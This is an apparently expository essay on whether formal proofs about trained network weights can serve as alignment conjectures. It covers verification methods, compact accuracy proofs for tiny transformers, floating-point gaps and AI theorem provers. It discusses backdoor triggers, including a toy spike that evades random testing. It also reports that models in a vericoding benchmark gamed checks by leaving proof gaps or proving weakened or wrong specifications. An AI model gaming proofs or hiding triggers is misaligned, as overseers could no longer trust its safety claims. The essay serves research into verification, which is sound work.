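# Whether formal statements about trained weights can serve as alignment conjectures

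## What a formal statement about a trained network is

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights, and once training stops they stay fixed, so the network computes one mathematical function. A claim about how the network behaves is therefore a claim about that function, and people can in principle prove or refute it as they would a claim about prime numbers.

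Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, would like to use this. We call an unproved statement about a network an alignment conjecture if proving or refuting it would help us judge whether an AI system is safe. Researchers most want statements that rule out a backdoor (behaviour built into a model that appears only on rare inputs, called triggers) or a hidden objective (a goal that a model pursues and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal). So far they have proved much more modest results, such as lower bounds on how accurately tiny transformers pick the largest of a few numbers. Transformers are the kind of network behind current language models. People disagree about whether anything similar can work for real models. Some expect AI systems that search for proofs to make it possible, others would accept calculated estimates instead,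 and sceptics think that proofs about large models are infeasible or would concern the wrong thing.

### From weights to a statement

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) treats a network as a graph in which every node applies a fixed function to the values that arrive at it. The graph defines a function f from one list of numbers to another, and properties of the network take the form "for any input x that meets this condition, the output f(x) meets that condition". In one of the book's examples, a network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions by giving each manoeuvre a score, and the aircraft takes the manoeuvre with the lowest score. The property is that if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own velocity is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for doing nothing is below 1,500. A single input that meets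 the condition but gives doing nothing a score of 1,500 or more would refute the property.

The same approach works for language models with a small adjustment. The network outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and other software draws from them at random. A statement about the model must therefore either be about those probabilities or treat the random draws as part of the input.

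The aircraft property covers all inputs of a certain kind, but many useful statements concern an average. For example, "the network is at least 90% accurate" makes sense only relative to a distribution D of inputs. *Competing with sampling*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, centres on the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D. Here M is the model, and C is a detector that outputs 1 when the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. With a perfect detector, this average is the model's rate of catastrophic outputs on D.

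A statement about an average can be true even if there are exceptions. A model can have a catastrophe rate below one in a million and still misbehave every time somebody types a particular phrase, as long as the phrase is rare in D. A statement about all inputs allows no exceptions, so it is more often false. The textbook gives the example of two image classifiers, one of them a smaller replacement for the other. They are very unlikely to agree on every possible image, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise and nobody cares how either network labels them.

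Statements also differ in how many networks they cover. An instance-level statement concerns one given set of weights, while a class-level statement concerns all or most networks of some kind. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved a class-level result about randomly initialised networks, which have not yet been trained, in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. The conjecture in their title, which comes from ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, is also class-level. It is roughly that every logic circuit of a certain type that has a certain very surprising property has a short explanation that a fast program can check.

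An instance-level statement about a network with finitely many inputs always has a proof or a refutation, because running the network on every input settles it. That proof or refutation may be impractically long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and each further token multiplies the number by 50,000. A class-level statement covers infinitely many networks, so running them cannot settle it, and it might be true without having any proof. ARC thinks its own conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics.

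In practice the two levels are used together. Jason Gross, who led the work on the tiny transformers, described how to Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. A program takes in a model's weights and computes a bound on the model's accuracy or error, and a theorem, proved once on paper, guarantees that the bound is valid for any weights. The theorem is class-level, and running the program on one model's weights gives an instance-level result.

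### One small network in full

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons of the most common type, the ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The claim is that y is at most 0.6 for every real number x between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such numbers, so trying them all is impossible.

Interval propagation takes the least computation of the available methods. It replaces each number in the computation with a range that certainly contains it. The input x lies in [0, 1], so ReLU(x) does too. x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its ReLU lies in [0, 0.5]. Their difference, y, is smallest when the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5, and largest when the first is 1 and the second is 0, so y lies in [−0.5, 1]. This range is correct, but its upper end is above 0.6, so the method produces neither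 a proof nor a counterexample.

It fails because it treats the two terms as independent, though both depend on the same x. The first term equals 1 only at x = 1 and the second equals 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so no x gives both values. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls this the dependency problem and illustrates it with a steering network whose angle must not exceed 20. With plain intervals, the computed range reaches 22. Keeping the input variables as symbols lets related terms cancel and narrows the range to between 6 and 16.

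The same method works on the small network if we split the input range at 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So y never exceeds 0.5, which is stronger than the claim.

Splitting without cancelling would have been a much poorer method. On the piece from 0.5 to 1, plain intervals again give an upper bound of 1. Cutting the piece into slices of width w lowers the bound to 0.5 + w, so five slices of width 0.1 are just enough to prove the claim. But no finite number of slices proves that y is at most 0.5, and slicing is impractical with many inputs, since ten slices per pixel of a 784-pixel image make 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a general version of this difficulty.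 For any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval propagation cannot prove.

Proving a bound on an average takes one more step. Gross's method is to divide the inputs into cases, bound the worst value in each, and average those bounds, weighting each by its case's share of the distribution. With the two cases from the proof, both bounds are 0.5, so the average of y over evenly spread inputs is provably at most 0.5. Splitting the lower half of the inputs in two lowers the bound to 0.4375. The true average is 0.375, and adding cases brings the bound closer to it but takes more work. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) automates the splitting for statements about probabilities.

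Cases can multiply quickly because each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combined settings. In the small network x is never negative, which fixes the first ReLU and leaves two cases. A network with 300 undecided ReLUs could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains that Reluplex, a well-known procedure, can in the worst case split the problem into an easy linear problem for every combination of settings. Katz and colleagues designed the procedure to split only where it must, and they report in *Reluplex* (2017) that in many cases it does not have to. Rough intervals also help, since a ReLU whose input range lies wholly on one side of zero needs no split. The general problem remains NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method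 exists.

Good verification tools still achieve a lot. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the yearly contest for them. A tool earned ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner combined case splitting with a refined form of bound propagation that keeps track of linear relations. Kaulen and colleagues nonetheless call neural network verification an open problem.

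### What random testing can establish

The obvious alternative to a proof is to run the network on random inputs and count failures. If the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs in D, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws from D is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a million trials, that bound is about three in a million. Unlike proofs, this method works equally well for networks of any size and requires no knowledge of their internals.

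Sampling has two limits. First, rarer failures require more samples. ARC considers a catastrophe that occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs, which would require around 10¹⁸ samples. The second limit is more serious for safety: the result concerns only the failure rate on D and implies nothing about a rare trigger.

Three extra neurons show this in the small network. Let w be half a billionth and add to y the term

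2 × 10⁹ × [ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.7 − w) + ReLU(x − 0.7 − 2w)]

This is zero everywhere except on an interval one billionth wide just above 0.7, where it rises to 1 and falls back. At the peak y is 1.5, so the claim that y is at most 0.6 is now false. The chance that any of a million random inputs lands on the spike is at most one in a thousand, so the test will almost certainly pass. Its conclusion that the failure rate is below three in a million is also correct, but anyone who knows where the spike is can hit it every time. Case splitting finds the spike without relying on chance, because the new neurons switch at three points near 0.7 and the proof has to check the intervals between them.

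### Proof checkers, and what they leave unchecked

A proof checker is a program that goes through a proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows by the rules. Lean is a widely used one, and also a programming language. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, chose it for a system that defines, runs and verifies neural networks in one place, partly because its kernel, the piece of code that everyone has to trust, is small. In Lean the claim about the original two-neuron network looks like this, with "max x 0" for ReLU(x):

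```lean
theorem small_network (x : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ x) (h1 : x ≤ 1) :
    max x 0 - max (x - 0.5) 0 ≤ 0.6
```

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess. Finding a proof and checking it are therefore separate tasks. For the small network, finding the proof meant noticing that x = 0.5 is the place to split, and checking it takes two lines of algebra. The difference in effort can be enormous for larger networks. Gross calls a proof compact if it is quick to check, however long it took to study the network beforehand.

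The kernel cannot check that the theorem is about the intended object. A model may exist as training code, as an exported file and as a formula in a paper, and converting between these can change it. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for the wrong padding convention (how the software fills out inputs that are too short) is still valid, but for a different computation. Similar errors can happen in pure mathematics. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean without proofs, includes a note about the accuracy of its formalisations.

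The most common mismatch of this kind concerns arithmetic. The Lean statement uses the real numbers, ℝ, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after most operations. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision with downward rounding, this comes out as 0 when computed from left to right and as 1 when the subtraction is done first. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) shows that even ax + b has two standard implementations that can disagree, because one rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, while the other rounds only once. So to specify the function a network computes, one has to fix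 the number format and the order of operations as well as the weights.

Single-precision numbers near 0.7 lie about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which is far wider than the spike, so the three switching points all round to the same value. If the machine adds up the three new terms first, they cancel exactly. The claim that y is at most 0.6 is then true of the network that runs, even though it is false of the network defined over the real numbers. A safety engineer should worry about the opposite case, where a property proved over the reals fails when the network runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the guarantees of two verifiers. One can state the property for machine arithmetic from the start. TorchLean allows the same network definition to stand for a computation over the reals,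 over single-precision numbers or over intervals. But Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the deployed network are considerably harder to compute, and most existing proofs are about real numbers.

### Four tests for an alignment conjecture

A statement about weights can be precise and still not be worth trying to prove. To serve as an alignment conjecture, it has to pass four tests.

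1. Someone can write it down. Every term needs a definition in terms of inputs, outputs, weights or the values inside the network. "y is at most 0.6" qualifies immediately. "The model never deceives its users" does not as it stands, since nobody has a formula for deceiving. Candidate formulas do exist for backdoors. A funding proposal on the platform Manifund, *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, admits that the theory of AI safety currently seems shorter of good definitions and conjectures than of proofs.

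2. It is probably true. Clean random trials and failed searches for a counterexample are evidence for this, as is some understanding of how the network works. A false conjecture need not be a total loss, because the counterexample may be a dangerous input that developers would want to know about. More often it will be a piece of noise, like the images on which the two classifiers disagree. Excluding the noise makes the statement more likely to be true and also harder to write down, so this test and the previous one pull against each other.

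3. A proof of feasible length exists, and someone can find it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the range of possible proofs about a network's accuracy. At one end is brute force over every input, which gives the exact figure and takes far too long. At the other is the remark that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work. Useful proofs lie in between and have to exploit some structure in the network, as the cancellation did in the two-neuron case. If a short proof exists but no person or machine can locate it, the statement still fails.

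4. The proof would be informative about safety. That y never exceeds a billion is easy to write down, true and easy to prove, and nobody learns anything from it. A bound of this sort is called vacuous. Suggestive names can hide the same emptiness. Under a post on the forum LessWrong, *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, a commenter looked at Lean theorems that an AI model had written about debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The commenter found trivial inequalities between integers, with variable names taken from debate. A proof checker has no way to catch that, so people have to judge what a statement is worth. It may well be the hardest of the four tests. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* reports a view common among verification researchers, its author included, that specifying the right property is harder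 than verifying it. Even the aircraft property needed an expert in collision avoidance to write it, and it covers a single situation in which the other plane is far away.

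## Accuracy bounds proved for very small transformers

The best evidence that people can state and prove useful facts about trained weights comes from networks too small to deploy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers and proved a lower bound on the accuracy of each. The networks are right on 99.92% of inputs on average. A proof that takes far less computation than trying every input guarantees 95.3%, and proofs that take even less guarantee about 70% or 30%. Two later papers extended the method to networks that do modular addition and networks that combine permutations.

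### A transformer that finds the largest number

The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ such sequences, or about 16.8 million, and accuracy is the fraction of them for which the network outputs the largest number. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could still test every sequence. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total, and took under an hour on one ordinary processor.

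The network is a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head, the component that moves information between positions. It has no MLP, the block of ReLU neurons that normally follows attention, and it represents each number as a vector of length 32. At the last position, the head gives each of the four input numbers a score. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, which yields four positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average what the four numbers contribute to each of the 64 possible answers. A direct path from the last input number to the output also contributes to each answer's total, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

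The team used mechanistic interpretability to work out, from the trained networks' internals, what algorithm they had learned for the task. The attention score of a number depends almost entirely on its size. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest inputs are 42 and 41, then 42 gets roughly 77% of the weight and 41 gets nearly all the rest. If the second-largest input is 30, then 42 gets practically all the weight. The head copies what it attends to, so the network outputs 42. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in around 0.01% of sequences.

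The rest of the network hardly contributes. The order of the inputs makes little difference to the scores, and when the researchers deleted the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Such experiments are the usual way to check an interpretation, but they fall well short of a proof because they test the effect of setting a component to zero, not the worst effect the component could have.

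### A program and a theorem

Each proof has the two-part form described earlier: a program, C, computes a bound from a network's weights, and a theorem, Q, guarantees that for every network M of this design,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

The complete proof for one network consists of Q and a record of every step of running C on the network's weights. The theorem is short compared with the list of weights, and even shorter compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic C performs.

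The bound holds even if the interpretation is wrong. The researchers used their account of the mechanism to decide what C should compute, but Q holds for any weights, including those of a network that works in a different way. On such a network, C would output a low number, perhaps zero, and the bound would still be true. The proofs are also reusable, so the team could write 102 programs and run them on all 151 networks without proving anything new for each one. One program tries every input, one makes moderate use of the network's structure, and the other 100 are variants of a design that needs less computation.

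These are informal proofs, like those in a mathematics paper. Gross told Filan that the theorems were on pen and paper at the time and that a proof assistant could handle them. For the design that needs less compute, the paper only sketches the argument for Q. It also leaves the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic to future work, but it outlines the two extra error estimates that would close the gap and says existing methods should supply them.

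### Three ways to prove the same kind of bound

The brute-force program runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. Q needs no argument because C outputs the accuracy by definition. The bound is exact and averages 99.92%, and Gross put the running time at a minute or a minute and a half. But each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64.

The next program is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64³, regardless of how many numbers the input contains. It relies on the fact that a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged. In this network, the amount by which a wrong answer beats the right one is mostly a weighted average over the input numbers, so the program can look for the worst case among extreme inputs and skip the mixtures. Allowing every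 possible weighting gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because the most extreme weighting puts no weight on the largest number, and the network then gets the wrong answer. The proof therefore has to be limited to weights that softmax can produce.

Gross and colleagues do this by comparing each sequence with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the input 17, 8, 42, 30, these include 17, 17, 42, 30 and 8, 8, 42, 30. The paper proves that if the network passes the check on all of these simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. So C only has to go through the combinations of largest number, last number, third number and how often the third one appears. For each combination it uses the least favourable order, which lowers the bound only slightly because order barely affects these networks. The average bound is 95.3%. Most of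 the missing 4.6 percentage points come from sequences that the network gets right but that have at least one simpler sequence that fails the pessimistic check.

To run in less than cubic time, the program can no longer consider each third number separately. It instead groups all numbers that are far enough below the largest, because attention to them is so weak that their exact value hardly matters. Suppose the largest number is 42, the last is 30 and "far enough" means at least 3 lower. The program then assumes that the other smaller numbers have the worst effect any number up to 39 could have. If the network would still output 42 under that assumption, a single check covers more than 4,500 sequences. Sequences that contain a 40 or a 41 count as failures, even if the network gets them right. In the network that the team studied most closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9% of all inputs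 as failures.

The program receives the required distances as a table. Even for this toy network, finding the table in the obvious way takes longer than the brute-force proof, though the paper says the search should be easy to speed up. This time doesn't count towards the length of the proof, because Q holds for any table and a badly chosen one only weakens the bound.

A second way to reduce computation is to treat the direct path separately. This brings back the dependency problem seen in interval propagation, because the program now takes the worst case of each related term on its own. Gross and colleagues lessen the problem by moving the average of one term into the other before taking worst cases, so that only the small variation around the average is counted twice. This raises the program's average accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

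### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The table gives average results for inputs of four numbers. In the formulas for the amount of computation, v is the vocabulary size (64), k the number of inputs (4) and d the length of the vectors (32). The operation counts are estimates rounded to powers of two.

| Program | How cost grows | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1) · k · d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
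| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified further | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

By this count, the cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of brute force, and the accuracy it certifies is less than five percentage points lower. The fair comparison is with a proof that uses no understanding of the network, and only runs it on some of the inputs and assumes that it fails on the rest. With half the computation of brute force, such a proof certifies an accuracy of at most 50%. With only as much computation as the cubic proof, it would certify far less than 0.01%.

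Further down the table, the bounds weaken quickly and each program saves less additional computation. The last two programs use less computation on the attention scores, but their totals hardly change because the v²d term remains. That term comes from the part of the network that copies numbers to the output. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that part without multiplying its matrices out in full, and they think this is partly because they do not understand well enough how it copies.

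The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with input length. The team trained another 604 networks, with inputs of five, ten and twenty numbers and, in one batch, a vocabulary of 128. With twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4%. For five and ten numbers with the original vocabulary, it gave 94.1% and 91.4%. These guarantees cover more inputs than anyone could ever run, but only for networks with one layer that perform a single task.

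Gross and colleagues also claim that shorter proofs require more understanding of the mechanism. They measure understanding by counting the free parameters that a proof leaves unexplained, meaning the values it has to check by enumeration. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, the cubic proof 2¹⁴, and the shortest proofs 2¹² or 2¹³. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of values a proof must enumerate is bound to be related to how long the proof takes.

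Comparing networks under the same type of proof gives better evidence. Some of the sub-cubic programs assume that the table of attention scores has one dominant pattern, in which bigger numbers get higher scores. In all 151 networks this pattern is hundreds of times stronger than the next one, but the ratio between the two varies, and networks that fit the assumption more closely tend to get tighter bounds. For the simplest of these programs, the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks with four inputs, and for between 22% and 42% in the other batches. So a more accurate description of a network does give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

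This result gave the method a second use. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge interpretability research, treats compact proofs as a test for causal explanations of a network, whatever method produced them. The test favors accurate explanations because they give tighter bounds, and simple ones because they give shorter proofs. Gross told Filan that his own project had shifted from trying to get proofs to measuring explanations, because proofs were so hard to get.

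### Structureless error

The bounds in the last two rows of the table differ by more than a factor of two. Both programs rest on the same account of how the network works, but they handle what that account leaves out differently. No interpretation matches a trained network exactly. Once the researchers subtract the part they can describe, many small terms remain that look like random noise and seem to do nothing. Gross and colleagues call the effect of these terms on a proof "structureless error", and a proof has to bound all of it.

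Suppose a hundred such terms feed into one score and each is either +0.01 or −0.01. If all of them have the same sign, the total is 1.0 in magnitude. If the signs are independent coin flips, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically around 0.1, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. The chance that all hundred signs agree is then about one in 10³⁰. This probability can't be used in a proof, because the weights are fixed and nobody has shown that their signs behave like coin flips. Without a proven reason for the cancellation, the bound must allow for a total of 1.0. With ten thousand terms, the worst case is a hundred times the typical total.

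The program could check a single sum by adding up its terms. In a network, however, the terms change with the input, and computing the sum for every input is the brute-force proof again. To use less computation, the program has to prove something about many sums at once without computing them.

The attention scores show what this costs in practice. They form a 64 × 64 table, which is the product of four smaller matrices. Multiplying these out would be too expensive for the shortest proofs. The researchers therefore take the strongest patterns out of each matrix, calculate their effect exactly, and try to bound the effect of the four remainders. In the network they examined most closely, the remainders can change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the true effect is too small to confuse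 even 41 with 42. These are the upper bounds they could prove on that 1.85 without multiplying everything out:

| Method | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four remainders | 2,732 |
| Work through the matrices one at a time, at a cost in line with the number of weights | 97 |
| Multiply the most that each remainder can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Combine some of the matrices first, then bound the largest difference within a row | 5.67 |

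An error of 5.67 is just small enough for a proof to distinguish neighbouring numbers. With an error of 97, a proof can establish which of two numbers gets more attention only if they are at least about 14 apart. An error of 2,732 is about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63, so a proof that allows for it cannot distinguish any two numbers. Switching from the row-difference method to a version that needs less computation lowered the average accuracy bound from 67.5% to 31.6%, even though the networks and the researchers' understanding of them had not changed.

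Many of the techniques in the proofs that need less computation, including the averaging trick and the row-difference method, are there to keep such errors small. What the network does can be described in a few sentences, and most of the ingenuity goes into proving that everything else in it does nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why noise fails to build up from layer to layer, in which case better interpretability would not remove the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, and ARC has since tried this kind of estimate on a max-of-K network. Gross also told Filan about a project that builds proofs from crosscoders, which are networks trained to describe another network's activations.

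### Adding on a clock face

The max-of-K networks contain no MLP, and most networks are hard to verify because of the ReLU neurons in their MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this difficulty in a network that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after dividing by 59, so that 40 and 30 give 11. The network has one layer and 512 ReLU neurons, and its attention is fixed to average the two inputs.

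Nanda and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that such networks represent numbers as points on circles, using sines and cosines of a few frequencies. Zhong and colleagues identified a variant, called the "pizza" algorithm, in which the MLP doubles the frequency of these waves. But Zhong and colleagues established the doubling by running the MLP on every input, and neither group explained how the neurons produce it.

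Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron has an angle φ, and for a given frequency k these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Up to a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs, a neuron computes ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) from the inputs a and b. It then adds this value to the score of each possible answer c, multiplied by cos(kc + 2φ). With infinitely many neurons, the sum over neurons would become an integral with a known value:

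∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, since the cosine of zero is 1. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under the curve.

This gives a provable bound on the rectangle error. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the curve can move only a limited distance from the top of a rectangle between one neuron's angle and the next. One pass through the list of neurons therefore gives a single bound that holds for all a, b and c. The calculation applies to the non-linear half of each ReLU, |x|/2. The other half, x/2, is linear and can be handled exactly. In the main network, the proved bound is 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The actual error, measured by trying all inputs,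 is 3% to 5%.

The bounds are between 11 and 16 times too large. They still rule out an MLP that contributes nothing, which would be compatible with an error of 100%. But they limit the error of only one component and don't establish how often the network gives the right answer, although it in fact always does. Yip and colleagues attribute the looseness to an incomplete understanding of the integration. Where rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it, the two errors partly cancel, and nobody knows a computationally efficient way to calculate by how much.

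In 100 of the 151 networks trained from different random starts, each neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output, as the explanation requires. Those 100 networks use 358 frequencies in total, and in 295 of these cases the measured errors were all below 10%. The median proved bound in those 295 cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive calculation that ignores the integral.

The study also corrected the pizza account, which predicts that the network's scores shrink towards zero for certain differences between the two inputs. A formula with this shrinking factor explains 86% of the variation in the actual scores, while a formula without it explains 98%. The scores don't shrink as predicted because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which compensates where the main signal fades. The study found this by regression, without directly using the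 proofs.

### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives proofs a bigger role. Its main task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons receives two rearrangements and has to name the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 14,400 possible inputs.

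Two teams had already published conflicting explanations. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network turns the rearrangements into matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues replied in 2024 that the neurons sort rearrangements into families known as cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the third place. Both teams had noticed something real about individual neurons, but Wu and colleagues found that neither had explained enough about how the neurons work together.

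In their own account, the network stores small sets of vectors, and each matrix only rearranges the vectors within a set. One set has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. Each pair of vectors in a set has at least one neuron, whose input and output weights depend on that pair. If a network followed this plan exactly, symmetry would make the right answer's score exceed the highest wrong answer's score by the same amount on all 14,400 inputs.

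The program first builds an idealised network that follows the plan exactly, using the real weights and a list that assigns each neuron to its set. It runs this network once to find the lead, which is the same for every input because of the symmetry. For each input, it then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It counts the inputs on which the lead exceeds this limit, since the real network must be right on those. The resulting accuracy bound is valid even if the list is wrong, but it will be low because the idealised network will be far from the real one.

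Wu and colleagues ran the program on 100 networks that were all essentially perfect at the task. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force takes (0.75 seconds against 2.20). The average proved accuracy across all 100 was only 50.4%, because the results clustered near 100% and at 0%.

When the researchers inspected the networks with a bound of zero, they found that many departed from the plan in one of two ways. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a direction that should have been the same for all pairs varied between them, which breaks the symmetry. The second kind also had larger weights and a worse training loss, so training may have got stuck in a poor solution. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither fault. The usual descriptions of single neurons fitted all 100 networks, so without the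 failed proofs the researchers might well have believed that they understood every one.

Wu and colleagues also turned the coset explanation into a program, which gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Stander and colleagues had supported the explanation with experiments that altered parts of the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be right, and the results again supported it. The experiments therefore could not show whether an explanation was complete.

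A bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, though, because the bound also depends on how someone turns the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have been too pessimistic when they did this for the cosets. Only a good bound is strong evidence, and it supports the explanation used to derive it.

### From accuracy to safety

All of this work concerns tasks for which a short formula gives the right answer. "The output equals the largest input" is unambiguous, so the first of the four tests for an alignment conjecture, that someone can write the statement down, is easy to meet. The tasks are also harmless, and a wrong answer from a max-of-K network is just a mistake that raises no further question about the network's goals.

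Like any average, these bounds also leave room for a backdoor. A guarantee of 95.3% permits errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a single sequence is enough for a backdoor trigger. Gross told Filan that the method adapts easily to stricter claims because it already works case by case. One can weight some cases more heavily or try to prove that no bad input exists, but he warned that the bounds may get much worse.

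The stricter claim has been proved for at least one of the permutation networks, for which Wu and colleagues' program returned an accuracy bound of exactly 100%. Floating-point error aside, that network answers every input correctly, so it has no trigger of any kind. The result depends on having a complete list of inputs and a known correct output for each, and brute force would have shown the same in about two seconds.

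## The case for giving such statements to AI theorem provers

People worked out all the proofs about max-of-K, modular addition and permutation networks by hand. Optimists think AI systems can take over this work. An AI theorem prover searches for proofs, usually in a language such as Lean. By October 2026, the best ones had produced Lean-checked proofs on research problems that had been open for decades.

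Giving such a statement to a prover can mean three things. One proposal is to search for proofs about a network's weights exactly as training left them. Another is to change the weights until a proof exists. A third is to have AI write out what the network has learned as ordinary code, and then prove properties of that code. The best-known advocates of provable safety mostly favour the third approach, which may not require any theorem about trained weights.

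### Why optimists want machine-found proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) treats theorem proving as a search problem. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one can be extremely hard. Checking a proof is easy by comparison. A complete checker for MetaMath, another proof language, takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Machine learning had already succeeded at other exponential searches, such as chess and Go. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI provers to break theorems into smaller steps, as mathematicians do. With two symbols to choose from, one search for a string of length 40 has about a trillion candidates, while two separate searches for strings of length 20 have about two million in total. The saving depends on guessing the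 right halfway point, which is often the hard part.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the prover. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Even a deceptive system that could write a persuasive report about its own safety could not get a sound checker to accept a proof of a false statement.

In interpretability work, OpenAI once had one GPT model label the neurons of another. Gross told Filan that it is hard to know how far to trust the labels, and that any score for them could stop being a good measure once somebody optimises for it (Goodhart's law). If the model had to produce a compact proof instead, Gross argued, it could only improve its score by finding a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

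Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof that the code met them. Models can cheat on such tasks by using Lean's "sorry" command, which leaves a gap in the proof, or by changing the property to something trivially true. Both tricks are easy to block automatically, but when the researchers read a sample of the accepted solutions, roughly a quarter were sound proofs of the wrong property. About 9% had met a specification that was too weak, and for another 15% the specification was a poor translation of the original.

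Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controlling very capable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough adversary may find. This is correct, but the shortest proof that a system is safe may be as long as a brute-force check of every state. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody could write down the proof, and failure to find a proof is only weak evidence of a flaw.

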